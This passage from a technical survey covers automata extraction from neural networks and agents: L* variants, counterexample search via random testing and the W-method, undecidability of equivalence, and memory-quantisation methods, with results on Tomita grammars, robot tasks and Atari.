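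The learner can no longer choose the observations freely. To ask about kkd, the experimenter has to find a level, a starting position or a random seed that makes this agent meet two keys and then a door. Some histories are possible in the game but impossible for this agent. For example, an agent that always turns left never sees what lies to the right. When a search for a history fails, the experimenter can't tell whether the history is impossible for the agent or just hard to reach.

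Some systems can be queried only as a whole. *CacheQuery* (2019) learns the rule that determines which stored item a processor's cache, a small fast memory, discards. The rule is built into the hardware, so the method answers queries about it by interacting with the whole cache. In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2020), the target is the game's reward rule, and an agent answers the queries by playing. A neural policy is easier to study because an experimenter can query it both alone and in the game. A state that appears only when the policy is queried alone reflects behaviour that this game doesn't bring out.

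### Getting more from each answer

A single action gives little information, and a network's output usually contains more. Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026), in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, study what a learner can do with next-symbol labels, which accompany a sequence that the target accepts. For each prefix of the sequence, the labels show whether the target accepts that prefix and which next symbols could still lead to an accepted sequence.

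Such labels are easy to get from a language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. Each label lists the symbols whose probability is above a cut-off. For a model trained on records of a board game, the labels would show which moves it treats as playable in each position.

Accepted sequences alone can't identify a machine. If the target accepts only sequences of 1s, every example also fits a machine that accepts everything. The labels rule that machine out because they show that no sequence starting with 0 is accepted. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that if a minimal DFA differs from a minimal target that accepts at least one sequence, the two machines' labels disagree on some sequence that the target accepts. For any bound on the number of states, a finite set of labelled examples is therefore enough to identify the target.

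Labels that list the possible next symbols make some machines much faster to find, but don't help with others. For the 20-symbol combination lock described earlier, the labels show the next correct symbol at each step, so 21 queries are enough instead of more than a million. The labels carry no information if the machine accepts every sequence that ends in a secret 20-symbol code, because adding the code to any sequence makes it acceptable. A query of length k then rules out at most k of the roughly one million codes.

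Learning from random examples also remains hard. Bhattamishra and colleagues show how to add one symbol to the end of every sequence so that all the labels become predictable except one, which gives the yes/no answer. An algorithm that learns quickly from examples with several labels would therefore also learn quickly from examples with only the yes/no answer, and earlier work showed that such an algorithm could break standard encryption.

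Their variant of L* gets around this by adding a query in which the model completes a given beginning. The learner first collects labelled sequences from the model and looks for the first label that its hypothesis gets wrong. It then turns the error into an ordinary counterexample:

- If the hypothesis wrongly accepts or rejects a beginning, that beginning is the counterexample.
- If the hypothesis allows a next symbol that the model rules out, the learner uses the hypothesis to find an accepted continuation, which the model will reject.
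- If the hypothesis rules out a symbol that the model allows, the model completes the sequence, and the hypothesis rejects the result.

The algorithm then proceeds like L*. If the model's accepted sequences form a regular language (one that some DFA recognises), the method runs in polynomial time. With high probability, the resulting DFA gets every label right on all but a small share of the sequences the model generates. The guarantee doesn't cover sequences the model rarely or never produces.

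The researchers tested the method on small transformers trained on 11 artificial languages, whose minimal DFAs had between 2 and 86 states. The method recovered the largest DFA, for a language of balanced brackets of four types nested up to three deep, from about 100 labelled sequences, while L* with only yes/no labels failed even with 1,000. Nearly all sequences drawn from the model are accepted, so yes/no labels seldom expose an error.

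The most useful result came from an imperfect network trained to generate binary sequences with an odd number of 1s, which a two-state DFA can recognise. A sample of 1,000 generated sequences contained no mistakes, but the extracted DFA had 26 states. The researchers searched for sequences on which the extracted DFA differed from the correct two-state machine and found 1,000 in 16 seconds. The network was wrong on 987 of them.

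In tests on byte-level language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, restricted to a few symbols, the smaller model was tasked with repeating "10". When the cut-off kept the most likely symbols up to a total probability of 0.9, the extracted machine differed from the correct one on two sequences, but at 0.95 it differed on more than 500. A machine extracted this way therefore describes both the network and the cut-off. The method also slows down badly beyond a few thousand states. For two types of brackets, the larger model generated correct sequences less than 30% of the time, and the learner passed 1,000 states without finding a DFA that fitted its examples.

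Only part of this applies to an agent that receives observations from a game. The set of actions above a cut-off can serve as a richer table entry. But the agent doesn't generate its next observation, so completing a history or finding out which observations could follow requires the game.

### ENAP: looking up answers in recorded trajectories

Robot control combines most of these difficulties, with camera images as input, continuous movements as output and often no way to test arbitrary histories. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents ENAP, a method that adapts L* to trajectories recorded from human demonstrations or from runs of an existing policy.

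An encoder turns each camera image and the robot's joint positions into a feature vector. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that does not need the number of clusters in advance, groups these vectors, and each cluster becomes an input symbol. A small recurrent network condenses the history of symbols and actions up to each time step into a second vector. Training makes these second vectors similar for neighbouring steps when the symbol stays the same and different when it changes, so that each phase of the task occupies its own region of the vector space.

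The modified L* works on these history vectors:

1. It starts with the vector at the beginning of the first trajectory as its only state.
2. A "membership query" looks up all recorded moments whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as a given state's vector. It returns the actions taken there and the vectors that came next.
3. If a next vector isn't close to any known state, it becomes a new state. This replaces the closedness test.
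4. Once no new states appear, the algorithm computes how often each state and symbol led to each next state, and the average action on each transition. The result is a Mealy machine with random transitions.
5. An "equivalence query" checks test trajectories. A trajectory passes if some path through the machine fits its symbols and comes close to its actions. If none does, the failing part of the trajectory supplies new states.

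At the end, the algorithm merges states that belong to the same stable phase. In a demonstration on a four-by-four grid, Pan and colleagues gave it two routes that separate at one cell and meet again later. After four rounds, the machine contained both the branch and the point where the routes rejoin.

The average action is too crude to control a robot arm, so a second network adds a correction based on the current state and image. When learning from demonstrations, ENAP alternates between rebuilding the state machine and training the encoder and the correction network.

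Pan and colleagues, who presented the work at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026, used about 400 trajectories for each simulated task and about 25 for each real one. The table gives success rates for ENAP and its best competitor:

| Task | Best competitor | ENAP |
|---|---|---|
| Stack two cubes (simulated) | 73.6% | 76.0% |
| Insert a peg (simulated) | 53.1% | 63.2% |
| Push a T-shaped block to either of two targets (simulated) | 50% | 94% |
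| Five steps in a fixed order (simulated) | 90.6% | 96.8% |
| Five steps that depend on one another (simulated) | 21.9% | 28.2% |
| Stack Lego bricks (real) | 58.8% | 88.2% |
| Sort coloured cans (real) | 76.5% | 94.1% |
| Move a clothes hanger (real) | 64.7% | 94.1% |

On the real tasks, the researchers compared ENAP, which used 23 million parameters, only with a fine-tuned version of π0.5, a general robot model with about 3.4 billion. All six real-world percentages are multiples of 1/17, which suggests 17 trials per task, so the gap in can sorting would amount to three trials. The T-block comparison is not quite like for like, because ENAP reused the image encoder of the specialist policies that had produced the training data. In cube stacking with the full data set, ENAP beat π0, the best of the large robot models, by only 2.6 percentage points, although the paper reports a gain of 8 points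 or more over such models.

The machines seem to capture some of the structure of the tasks. In Lego stacking, the "align" state has a transition back to itself, which the robot used to try again when a brick didn't fit. With six starting positions for the brick, the machine had only three branches because it grouped similar positions. The results depend on how similar two history vectors must be to count as one state, and an intermediate threshold worked best.

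ENAP does not explain an existing agent, however. Its lookups can't show what a policy would do after an unrecorded history, which is the main purpose of a membership query. Even when the trajectories come from a trained policy, the algorithm never queries that policy, and the success rates are those of the new controller. Pan and colleagues measure how far the machine's average actions are from the recorded ones, but they treat a very close match as a possible sign of overfitting. For the two five-step tasks, they extracted the machine from a policy called FLOWER. On the harder task, FLOWER completed all five steps in 15.9% of attempts and ENAP in 28.2%, so the new controller doesn't behave like the policy it came from.

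## Searching for counterexamples when equivalence cannot be checked exactly

L* stops only when the teacher approves its hypothesis, so if the teacher approves a wrong machine, L* returns it. In the run on the two-key agent, a less thorough teacher could have approved the first hypothesis, a single-state machine that always walks. No one can compare a neural network with the hypothesis on every possible sequence, so a program searches for a counterexample and approves the hypothesis if it finds none within some limit. How strongly this approval supports the hypothesis depends on which sequences the program tested.

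### Why there is no exact check

A program can compare two DFAs in polynomial time, as *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes, but comparing a DFA with a network is much harder. Someone who can only run the network always leaves longer sequences untested, and agreement on every sequence of length 10 does not prove agreement at length 11.

Access to the network's weights doesn't make an exact equivalence check possible in general. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no program can decide, for every recurrent network of a common type, whether it is equivalent to a given probabilistic automaton. These networks are language models, which assign a probability to each sequence. They use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and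 their memory values are exact fractions of any length.

The proof relies on an older result that such a network can simulate any computer program by storing the program's data in the digits of its memory values. Marzouk and de la Higuera build a network that simulates a chosen program while reading a sequence of a's. As long as the program is running, the network assigns probability ½ to another a and ½ to the end of the sequence. A one-state machine can assign the same probabilities. If the program halts, one memory unit switches on and the network's probabilities change. The network and the one-state machine are therefore equivalent only if the program runs forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide whether a program does. No general method can compute a distance between the network and the machine either, because a distance of zero would mean they are equivalent.

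Restricting the question helps only partly. Comparing the two models only on sequences up to a given length is still EXP-hard, so the worst case takes time exponential in the number of digits of the length limit, though not in the limit itself. If the network's probabilities add up to 1, a program can decide whether the two models ever assign a sequence probabilities that differ by more than some amount c. It goes through the sequences until the rest have a total probability below c in each model, so none of them can differ by more than c. With a length limit, this problem is NP-hard, even for a network that needs only two bits per weight.

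These results apply less directly to L* than they might seem to. Real networks have finite precision, so an exact comparison is possible in principle, but they have far too many memory settings to check one by one. The NP-hardness proof uses a network with no memory. The difficulty comes from the automaton, which can take many paths through the same sequence, whereas L* proposes only deterministic machines. Marzouk and de la Higuera list the case closest to L* as open, namely whether a program can always tell if a DFA accepts exactly the sequences whose probability reaches a cut-off. However, their paper seems to settle this for general ReLU networks, because it shows that no program can always tell whether this set of sequences is empty. Checking for emptiness amounts to comparing the network with a DFA that rejects everything.

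### Random testing and its guarantee

The simplest substitute for an exact check is to draw random sequences and compare the outputs. Angluin showed in 1987 how many sequences this takes. Let D be the distribution from which the tester draws, ε the share of errors the tester will tolerate, and δ the acceptable probability of failure. In the form that Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, gives, the number of samples for the t-th equivalence query is

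m = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + t · ln 2)

If the hypothesis is wrong on more than a share ε of the sequences from D, each sample exposes it with probability greater than ε. All m samples therefore miss the error with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most δ/2ᵗ. Over all rounds, these probabilities add up to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the tester never approves a machine that is wrong on more than a share ε of the sequences from D. An approved machine is therefore called "probably approximately correct" (PAC).

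With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first check needs 369 samples, and each later check needs about 69 more than the one before. The first check is almost certain to reject the machine that always walks. A random sequence of three observations has a 1 in 27 chance of being kkd, so the probability that none of 369 such sequences is kkd is less than one in a million.

Random sampling is likely to miss rare triggers. Suppose an agent follows the two-key rule except that it does something different at the end of one particular sequence of ten observations. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of that length, and 369 random ones include the trigger only about 0.6% of the time, so the check will almost certainly approve a machine without the trigger. The guarantee still holds, because an error on one sequence in 59,049 is far below the permitted 1%. Setting ε to 1/59,049 would raise the first check to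 about 218,000 samples, and each additional symbol in the trigger would triple that number.

The guarantee also applies only to the sampling distribution D. If the samples come from recorded games, it covers play in similar games but not a new level. If they are uniformly random, it may cover sequences that rarely matter. Muškardin warns that PAC figures can make people overconfident when D doesn't match how the system will be used.

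### The W-method

Uniform random tests make no use of the hypothesis. The W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow developed independently, uses it to build a finite set of tests that can prove equivalence, provided the tester knows a limit on the size of the target. Let e be the number of states that the target may have beyond those of the hypothesis. Following *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024), each test joins three parts:

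- a sequence that leads to one of the hypothesis's states,
- any sequence of up to e + 1 symbols,
- a suffix from a set W that contains a distinguishing suffix for every pair of states in the hypothesis.

The middle part can reach states that the hypothesis lacks, and the suffix checks whether the target is in the state that the hypothesis predicts. If the target has at most e extra states and passes every test, it is equivalent to the hypothesis.

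For the two-key agent's first hypothesis, W needs no suffixes to tell states apart because there is only one state, so the tests are all sequences of up to e + 1 observations. With e = 1, the tests have at most two observations, so the agent never opens a door and the wrong machine passes. With e = 2, the tests include kkd. For the final three-state hypothesis with e = 0, every test is already an entry in L*'s table, so the tester has to allow for extra states to learn anything new.

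The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of extra states allowed for. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) puts it on the order of n²|Σ|ᵉ⁺¹ for a hypothesis with n states, where e is the number of extra states and Σ is the set of possible observations, and explains that the exponential factor is unavoidable. In the example with the ten-symbol trigger, the true machine needs ten extra states to track progress through the secret sequence. With three starting points, 3¹¹ full-length middle parts and two suffixes, the W-method runs more than a million tests. With 100 different observations instead of three, allowing for just four extra states would require 10 billion middle parts.

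The tester also has to choose e without knowing the target. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) points out that there is usually no sensible small limit for a black box, because every yes/no variable inside it can double the number of states. It also shows that the tests catch more than the original guarantee covers, including all errors in some machines whose number of extra states grows exponentially with e. Still, there is no obvious reason to choose e = 2 over e = 20 for a network. The W-method is still a standard result in testing, and *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) describes tests of this kind as a common way to answer L*'s equivalence queries.

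### Using the network's memory to guide the search

An experimenter can read a recurrent network's memory vector after every step, which isn't possible with an ordinary black box. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018, extended version 2022), Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav use these vectors to look for counterexamples.

Their program divides the space of memory vectors into regions and treats each region as one state. This gives a second finite-state machine alongside L*'s hypothesis. To find a region's transitions, the program takes the first vector that landed there and runs the network for one more step on each symbol. Both machines are guesses about the same network, so if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the network itself can show which. An equivalence query works as follows:

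1. At the first query, all memory vectors belong to a single region. Later queries keep the regions from earlier ones.
2. The program explores the regions from the starting vector and follows the same symbols through the hypothesis. It notes which hypothesis state goes with each region.
3. If the network accepts a history that the hypothesis rejects, or the other way round, that history is a counterexample.
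4. If the program returns to a region while the hypothesis is in a different state than before, there is a conflict. Two histories have led to one region but to two hypothesis states. The hypothesis is minimal, so some suffix distinguishes these states, and the program runs the network on both histories followed by that suffix.
5. If the hypothesis is wrong about either result, the program returns that sequence to L* as a counterexample.
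6. If the hypothesis is right about both, the network does treat the two histories differently, so the region is too coarse. The program splits it and continues.
7. If the program finishes exploring without a conflict, it approves the hypothesis.

The program makes the split by training a support-vector classifier, a standard method that separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap and can use a curved boundary. Each split adds only one region, whereas earlier methods fixed a grid or a set of clusters in advance.

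The two-key agent illustrates a conflict, with actions in place of "accept" and "reject". Suppose L* has proposed the correct three-state machine and all memory vectors are still in one region. The program starts with the empty history, in state 0. It then feeds in k, which moves the hypothesis to state 1 but leaves the memory vector in the same region. The suffix kd distinguishes these states, so the program runs the network on kd and kkd. If the agent walks after kd and opens after kkd, the hypothesis is right and the region needs splitting. If the agent walks both times, kkd is a counterexample.

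The method never returns a false counterexample, because the program checks each one on the network. Every state in the extracted machine therefore reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour, and describing that behaviour exactly would take at least as many states as the extracted machine has.

As Weiss and colleagues state, an approval doesn't prove equivalence. One vector stands for a whole region, but other vectors in that region may lead to different behavior. The two guesses can also agree because both are too simple. For example, suppose L* proposes the machine that always walks while there is only one region. The program tries k, d and n once each, finds that the agent walks every time, and approves.

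To prevent this, the researchers give the program one accepted and one rejected sequence to try against every hypothesis, or let it try some random samples. The first split is also more drastic than the rest, cutting the space along up to ten memory dimensions at once, which can create about a thousand regions. When the researchers removed these precautions in the extended version, the program approved most of L*'s first hypotheses immediately, and the average accuracy of the extracted machines fell from at least 88% to between 54% and 75%.

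### Results on formal languages

Weiss and colleagues first tried the seven Tomita grammars, a traditional set of small test languages over the symbols 0 and 1. One contains only sequences of 1s, for example, and another contains every sequence without three 0s in a row. None needs more than five states. They trained one network per language, and the program recovered the correct machine for each in under two seconds. These languages are too easy to show that the memory vectors help, because in the extended version, random sampling with up to 1,000 sequences per query also recovered all seven machines, in about ten seconds each.

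The next targets were randomly generated DFAs with five or ten states. For nine GRU networks (a common kind of recurrent network) trained on ten-state targets, the extracted machines agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of sampled sequences on average, even at a length of 1,000. Six of these nine runs hit the 30-second time limit, and one of them ended with 155 states. For 36 of the 54 random targets, the program ended with exactly the target DFA. This count excludes any machine that faithfully reproduced a network's mistakes. In one case, the program approved a two-state machine for a five-state target.

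Balanced parentheses gave a clearer comparison with random testing. The alphabet was the 26 letters and the two parentheses, and a sequence belonged to the language if every opening parenthesis had a matching closing one. No finite machine can recognise this language at every depth of nesting, but machines with more states can follow it deeper. After 400 seconds, the results for two networks were:

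| Network | Depth reached with memory vectors | Depth reached with random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 8 | 2 |
| LSTM (another common type) | 8 | 3 |

Random strings of letters and parentheses rarely contain nested, balanced pairs, so the sampler took 32.6 seconds to find its second counterexample for the GRU network. The other search found (()) in 1.2 seconds, and almost every counterexample after that was nested one level deeper than the last. It also found an unbalanced sequence that the GRU network accepted despite classifying all of its roughly 44,700 training examples correctly.

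Another network learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the program found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The random sampler found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one the researchers had supplied. But the extraction failed. After 178 seconds, L* proposed a 134-state machine whose accuracy on the training examples was close to chance, and the program then ran out of time.

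A network trained to recognize sequences in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them, had perfect training and test accuracy. L* proposed the correct machine for this language after 9.5 seconds. About 85 seconds later, the counterexample search found that the network accepted "aca11", which contains only the first digit. After 400 seconds, the hypothesis had grown to 118 states and was closer to what the network had learned than the first machine was.

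In most failures, the search found the network's mistakes, and then the hypothesis grew and L* slowed down. In the extended version, the researchers extracted machines from 40 imperfectly trained networks, with ten-state targets over ten symbols. Raising the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds improved accuracy only slightly. The average equivalence query took less than 1.5 seconds, while in each of the 1,000-second runs a single round of membership queries took at least 314 seconds, so faster counterexample searches would not have helped those runs much. The researchers suggest replacing L* with TTT.

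### Black-box tests guided by the hypothesis

Muškardin and co-workers asked whether a tester needs the memory vectors. Their main method, random-W, is a variant of the W-method that takes less computation. Each test goes to a known state of the hypothesis, continues with a random sequence and ends with a randomly chosen distinguishing suffix. The tester runs the same number of tests from every state, including states that random play rarely reaches. Unlike the W-method, random-W does not prove equivalence.

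The researchers trained new networks on the Tomita grammars, all with perfect training and test accuracy, and gave each method 500 seconds. The table shows the number of states in the extracted machines, next to the number that the language itself requires:

| Tomita grammar | States required | Memory vectors (Weiss and colleagues) | Random sampling | Random-W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
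| 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 3 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

L* adds a state only when the network's answers require one, so the larger machines show that random-W found more of the networks' behaviour. On six of the seven languages, it found mistakes that perfect test scores had not revealed. Size is an imperfect measure of accuracy, though Muškardin treats it as one. The 134-state machine for email addresses was nearly useless on ordinary examples. Several of the networks may also have no finite machine of manageable size, in which case the number of states extracted depends on the time limit.

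A more direct test was to use one method to look for errors in a machine that another had approved. For a balanced-parentheses network, the search through memory vectors approved a machine after two counterexamples, and random-W then found six more, each in under five seconds. Random sampling with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 also stopped after two counterexamples. By the formula above, its last check covered about 6,700 sequences, yet random-W found an error in the resulting machine after 15 tests. This doesn't contradict the PAC guarantee, because random-W draws its tests from a different distribution.

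The researchers also tried a variant that gives priority to symbols that change the hypothesis's state. Only parentheses, not letters, do this here, so the variant needed at most 14 tests for each counterexample. It works well because someone knew what kind of structure to expect.

On the third Tomita grammar, both random sampling and random-W soon found the correct five-state machine. Random sampling then took 33,929 samples to find a string that the network classified differently from this machine, while random-W took 1,428 tests. Random-W found each of the next six counterexamples in 4 to 124 tests, because each counterexample added states from which to start new tests.

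### Transformers

A transformer doesn't carry a fixed-size memory vector from one step to the next, so the method of Weiss and colleagues doesn't apply to it directly, but Random-W only needs the network's outputs. *TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to extract simple models from trained recurrent networks and transformers. The networks had learned from sequences of symbols, some artificial and some from real problems such as language processing. The first-place entry, presented in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig), used this kind of black-box testing.

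The contest's yes/no classification part had 11 networks. According to Muškardin, five of them behaved like DFAs with two to nine states. The eight-state machine made no errors on the contest's hidden test data, but stronger testing found two more states. For another network, an 18-state machine had an error rate of 0.0002% on the hidden data, yet a stronger search found many counterexamples. The team found no DFA that behaved like three of the networks, but machines from runs it cut short misclassified at most 0.014% of the hidden data. The method found no useful structure in one network. For networks that output probabilities, the team grouped the outputs into 10 to 200 intervals and learned Moore machines with 55 to 1,412 states.

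### No tests on game-playing policies

The networks in these experiments classified sequences or assigned probabilities to them, and none was a game-playing policy. Muškardin also works on reinforcement learning, but there the learned automata describe an agent's environment, and one of their uses is generating tests for agents.

Both approaches could in principle work on a policy. The method of Weiss and colleagues uses a memory vector, which a recurrent policy has, and random-W only has to run the network. But the networks above have at most a few dozen different input symbols, and an agent that takes images as input may need far more. Histories that the game can't produce would also cause the same problems for these tests as for membership queries.

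## Extracting the machine from the network's memory

An older approach to extraction builds the machine from the network's memory, whereas L* uses the network's outputs. The experimenter runs the network, records its memory vector after every step, decides which vectors count as the same state, and notes which state follows which on each input. This requires no equivalence queries, and researchers have used it on game-playing agents, including several that play Atari games.

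*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which every distinct memory vector is a state. If enough histories lead to exactly the same vectors, every transition eventually leads to a known state, and the machine is finite. However, a network that behaves like the two-key agent may have slightly different vectors after kk and kkn, even though these histories are equivalent. The experimenter therefore has to decide which differences to ignore.

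### Grids and clusters

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, divide the range of each of the N memory units, 0 to 1, into q equal intervals, which gives a grid of qᴺ cells. Their program starts in the cell containing the initial vector and feeds in each symbol. Whenever it reaches a new cell, it adds a state and continues from the first vector that landed there. When no new cells are left to explore, a standard algorithm minimises the machine. In their worked example, a network with two memory units has learned to accept strings without three 0s in a row. With q = 3, the search reaches six of the nine cells, and minimising gives the correct four-state machine.

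The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of memory units. Eight units with three intervals each give 6,561 cells. The Atari agents of Koul and colleagues have 32 units, which give about 4.3 billion cells with two intervals per unit and nearly two quadrillion with three. The search skips cells that the network never enters, but a fine grid can still spread the vectors of one state over a great many cells. If the grid is too coarse, vectors with different behaviour can fall in the same cell, and the only remedy is to divide every unit more finely.

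The choice of q also affects the result. Omlin and Giles trained networks on strings labelled by a random ten-state DFA and extracted machines with q from 2 to 10. A single network could give several different minimal machines that all classified the training strings correctly. The smallest of these was usually the best model of the language. For networks trained on 1,000 strings, the average error rates on random strings of length 1,000 were:

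| Model | Error rate |
|---|---|
| the network itself | 4.59% |
| smallest machine consistent with the training strings | 0.02% |
| other consistent machines | 4.41% |

This is an excellent result for recovering the language, but the smallest machine describes the network less accurately because it leaves out the network's mistakes on about one string in 22.

Clustering avoids the fixed grid by grouping the vectors that occur, but with common methods such as k-means the experimenter has to choose the number of groups. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) returns to clustering, keeping the most common transition for each cluster and symbol and splitting clusters to resolve conflicting transitions. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) presents a method for very large or infinite alphabets, which would be useful for agents that take images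 as input.

### Nearby vectors with different futures

Both grids and clusters assume that nearby vectors behave alike. A 1996 theorem by Casey, cited in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, partly supports this. It shows that a recurrent network that robustly learns a regular language must organise its memory to match the language's automaton.

Other networks can break the assumption completely. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* describes a network with three memory units that outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. He started it from 1,000 memory vectors within a ball of radius 0.01. At step 7, some runs output A and others B, and by step 50 the vectors had spread over the full range of values the network's memory takes. However small the cells are, a cell in such a network eventually has to lead to several others. The extracted machine then appears to move at random, although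 the network is deterministic.

Kolen also shows that the choice of regions can change what kind of machine a system seems to be. In his example, an observer checks the position of a dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals. If the observer divides the circle into left and right halves, the sequences from all rotation speeds together form a context-free language. Dividing it into three regions gives a context-sensitive language, which requires a more powerful machine. No finite-state machine can recognise either language.

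Casey's theorem applies to networks that have robustly learned a finite-state task, which Kolen's examples have not. The experimenter doesn't know in advance whether a trained agent has. Kolen accepts that this hardly matters if the network is only a means of designing a machine, but it matters a great deal if the goal is to explain the network. L* would keep finding suffixes that separate Kolen's vectors, rather than grouping them by distance, so the machine would keep growing.

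### Quantised bottlenecks

Koul and colleagues let a second network learn how to divide the memory. They use an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a middle layer, and they allow the units in this layer only the values −1, 0 and +1. For an input x,

b(x) = D(quantize(E(x)))

where E is the encoder, D is the decoder, and "quantize" rounds each value to the nearest of the three levels. The method has six steps:

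1. Run the trained agent and record its observation features f and memory vectors h. For Atari, the researchers also made the agent act at random part of the time, to get more varied data.
2. Train one autoencoder on the features and another on the memory vectors.
3. Insert both into the agent, so that f and h pass through them on their way to the rest of the network.
4. If the score drops, fine-tune the new network to match the original agent's action probabilities on recorded play.
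5. Run the new network and record each transition: the old memory code, the observation code, the new memory code and the action. Each distinct memory code becomes a state, and each distinct observation code becomes an input symbol.
6. Minimise the resulting Moore machine, and merge observation symbols that have the same effect in every state.

In step 2, a small change in the input usually leaves the rounded value the same, so training gets no signal about which way to adjust the encoder. The researchers therefore ignore the rounding when they compute the adjustments. They also use the activation function φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), which is flat around x = 0 and so makes it easier for a unit to settle on the middle level.

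A layer of 64 units has 3⁶⁴ possible codes, or about 3.4 × 10³⁰, but only those that occur during play become states. For Atari, the researchers also had to start from a trained agent because they couldn't train a good network with discrete memory from scratch. Hudák and colleagues criticise the design because the number of codes can still grow exponentially, the memory updates can't be random, and the training is biased because it ignores the rounding. In their own method, the user chooses the number of states.

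### Results on tasks with known machines

Koul and colleagues first tested the method on Mode Counter, a family of artificial tasks in which the agent has to name which of four hidden modes is active at each step. In the "Amnesia" version, the current observation is enough. In "Blind", the observations carry no information, so the agent has to count steps. "Tracker" requires both counting and observing. The smallest correct machines for these tasks have 4, 10 and 10 states, respectively.

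The researchers tried four combinations of autoencoder sizes on each task. In 11 of the 12 cases, the method found the exact minimal machine. The exception was Tracker with the smallest autoencoders, where the machine had 50 states and was 98% accurate. Neither autoencoder caused errors on its own, so the researchers attribute the result to the combined error of the two.

On the Tomita grammars, the result can depend heavily on the size of the autoencoder. The network for the fifth grammar was perfect on its test strings. With 16 middle units, the method extracted the correct four-state machine, but with 8 it extracted one with 115 states and 96% accuracy. For the sixth grammar, the extracted machines had 11 or 12 states instead of three. The network for that grammar was only 99% accurate, so some of the extra states may reflect its mistakes.

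### Results on Atari

The next table shows the results for six Atari games. The ranges cover four combinations of autoencoder sizes.

| Game | Original score | Score of extracted machine | States before minimising | States after | Observation symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
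| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The Freeway agent, like the Bowling agent described earlier, ignored the screen. It simply moved up at every step.

In Breakout, the score fell from 773 to between 25 and 85 when the researchers inserted the autoencoders, and fine-tuning recovered only about half of the original score. They traced the remaining loss in Breakout and Space Invaders to rare moments that the autoencoders reproduced badly, such as when the Breakout agent has to press the fire button. Training minimises the average error, so a moment that occurs once in a long game has little influence on it, even if the rest of the game depends on that moment.

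Two policies can also get the same score with different actions, so equal scores don't prove equal behaviour. This is more of a concern after fine-tuning, because the extracted machine describes the fine-tuned network, not the original agent.

### How minimising fills gaps

The table from step 5 contains only transitions that occurred during play. To minimise it, Koul and colleagues used a 1959 method for tables with missing entries. Like the "don't care" entries described earlier, the missing entries can be filled in whatever way allows the most states to be merged.

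Suppose the two-key agent's only recorded game has the observations nothing, key, key, door (nkkd), and the agent opens the door at the end. The smallest Mealy machine that fits this record has one state and opens every door. A machine that ignores its observations and opens on the fourth step also fits. L* can rule out the first machine by querying the agent with a door as the first observation (d), and the second by querying it with four steps of nothing (nnnn). The agent walks on the last step of each query, whereas the machine being tested would open.

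The Atari machines probably have many such gaps. Danesh and colleagues applied the same extraction method to Pong and got a machine with 383 states and 369 observation symbols, in which each state led to only one other state. With almost as many symbols as states, a symbol may well be enough to identify the moment in the game, which would let a machine choose the right action from the symbol alone. So the three-state machine for Pong shows that memory isn't needed to reproduce the recorded play, but the network may still use its memory.

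Their Boxing machines are an even clearer case. Before minimising, no state in either machine had more than one successor, so the agent went through a fixed sequence. After minimising, the machines had 19 and 14 states, and every state branched on the observation, although a fixed sequence needs no branches. Minimising probably merged different moments of the sequence, so the next state then had to depend on the screen.

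Minimising the machine can also lower the score. In Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft from varying starts, minimising reduced the average score from 205 to 147 with one pair of autoencoders and from 180 to 165 with the other. An exactly equivalent machine would lose points only by chance, so the minimal machine was probably using transitions that nobody had recorded.

### Decision points instead of minimal states

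Danesh and colleagues therefore start with the large machine and simplify how it is drawn:

- A sequence of states without branches becomes a single arrow labelled with its length.
- A loop that the agent goes through only once per visit becomes part of such a sequence.
- Several arrows between the same two states become one.
- Periods at the start and end of the game when actions have no effect also become single arrows.

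These changes don't affect the agent's behaviour. The states that remain are decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. In one Pong machine with 384 states, only one decision point remained. The agent reached it once per round and then entered one of three loops.

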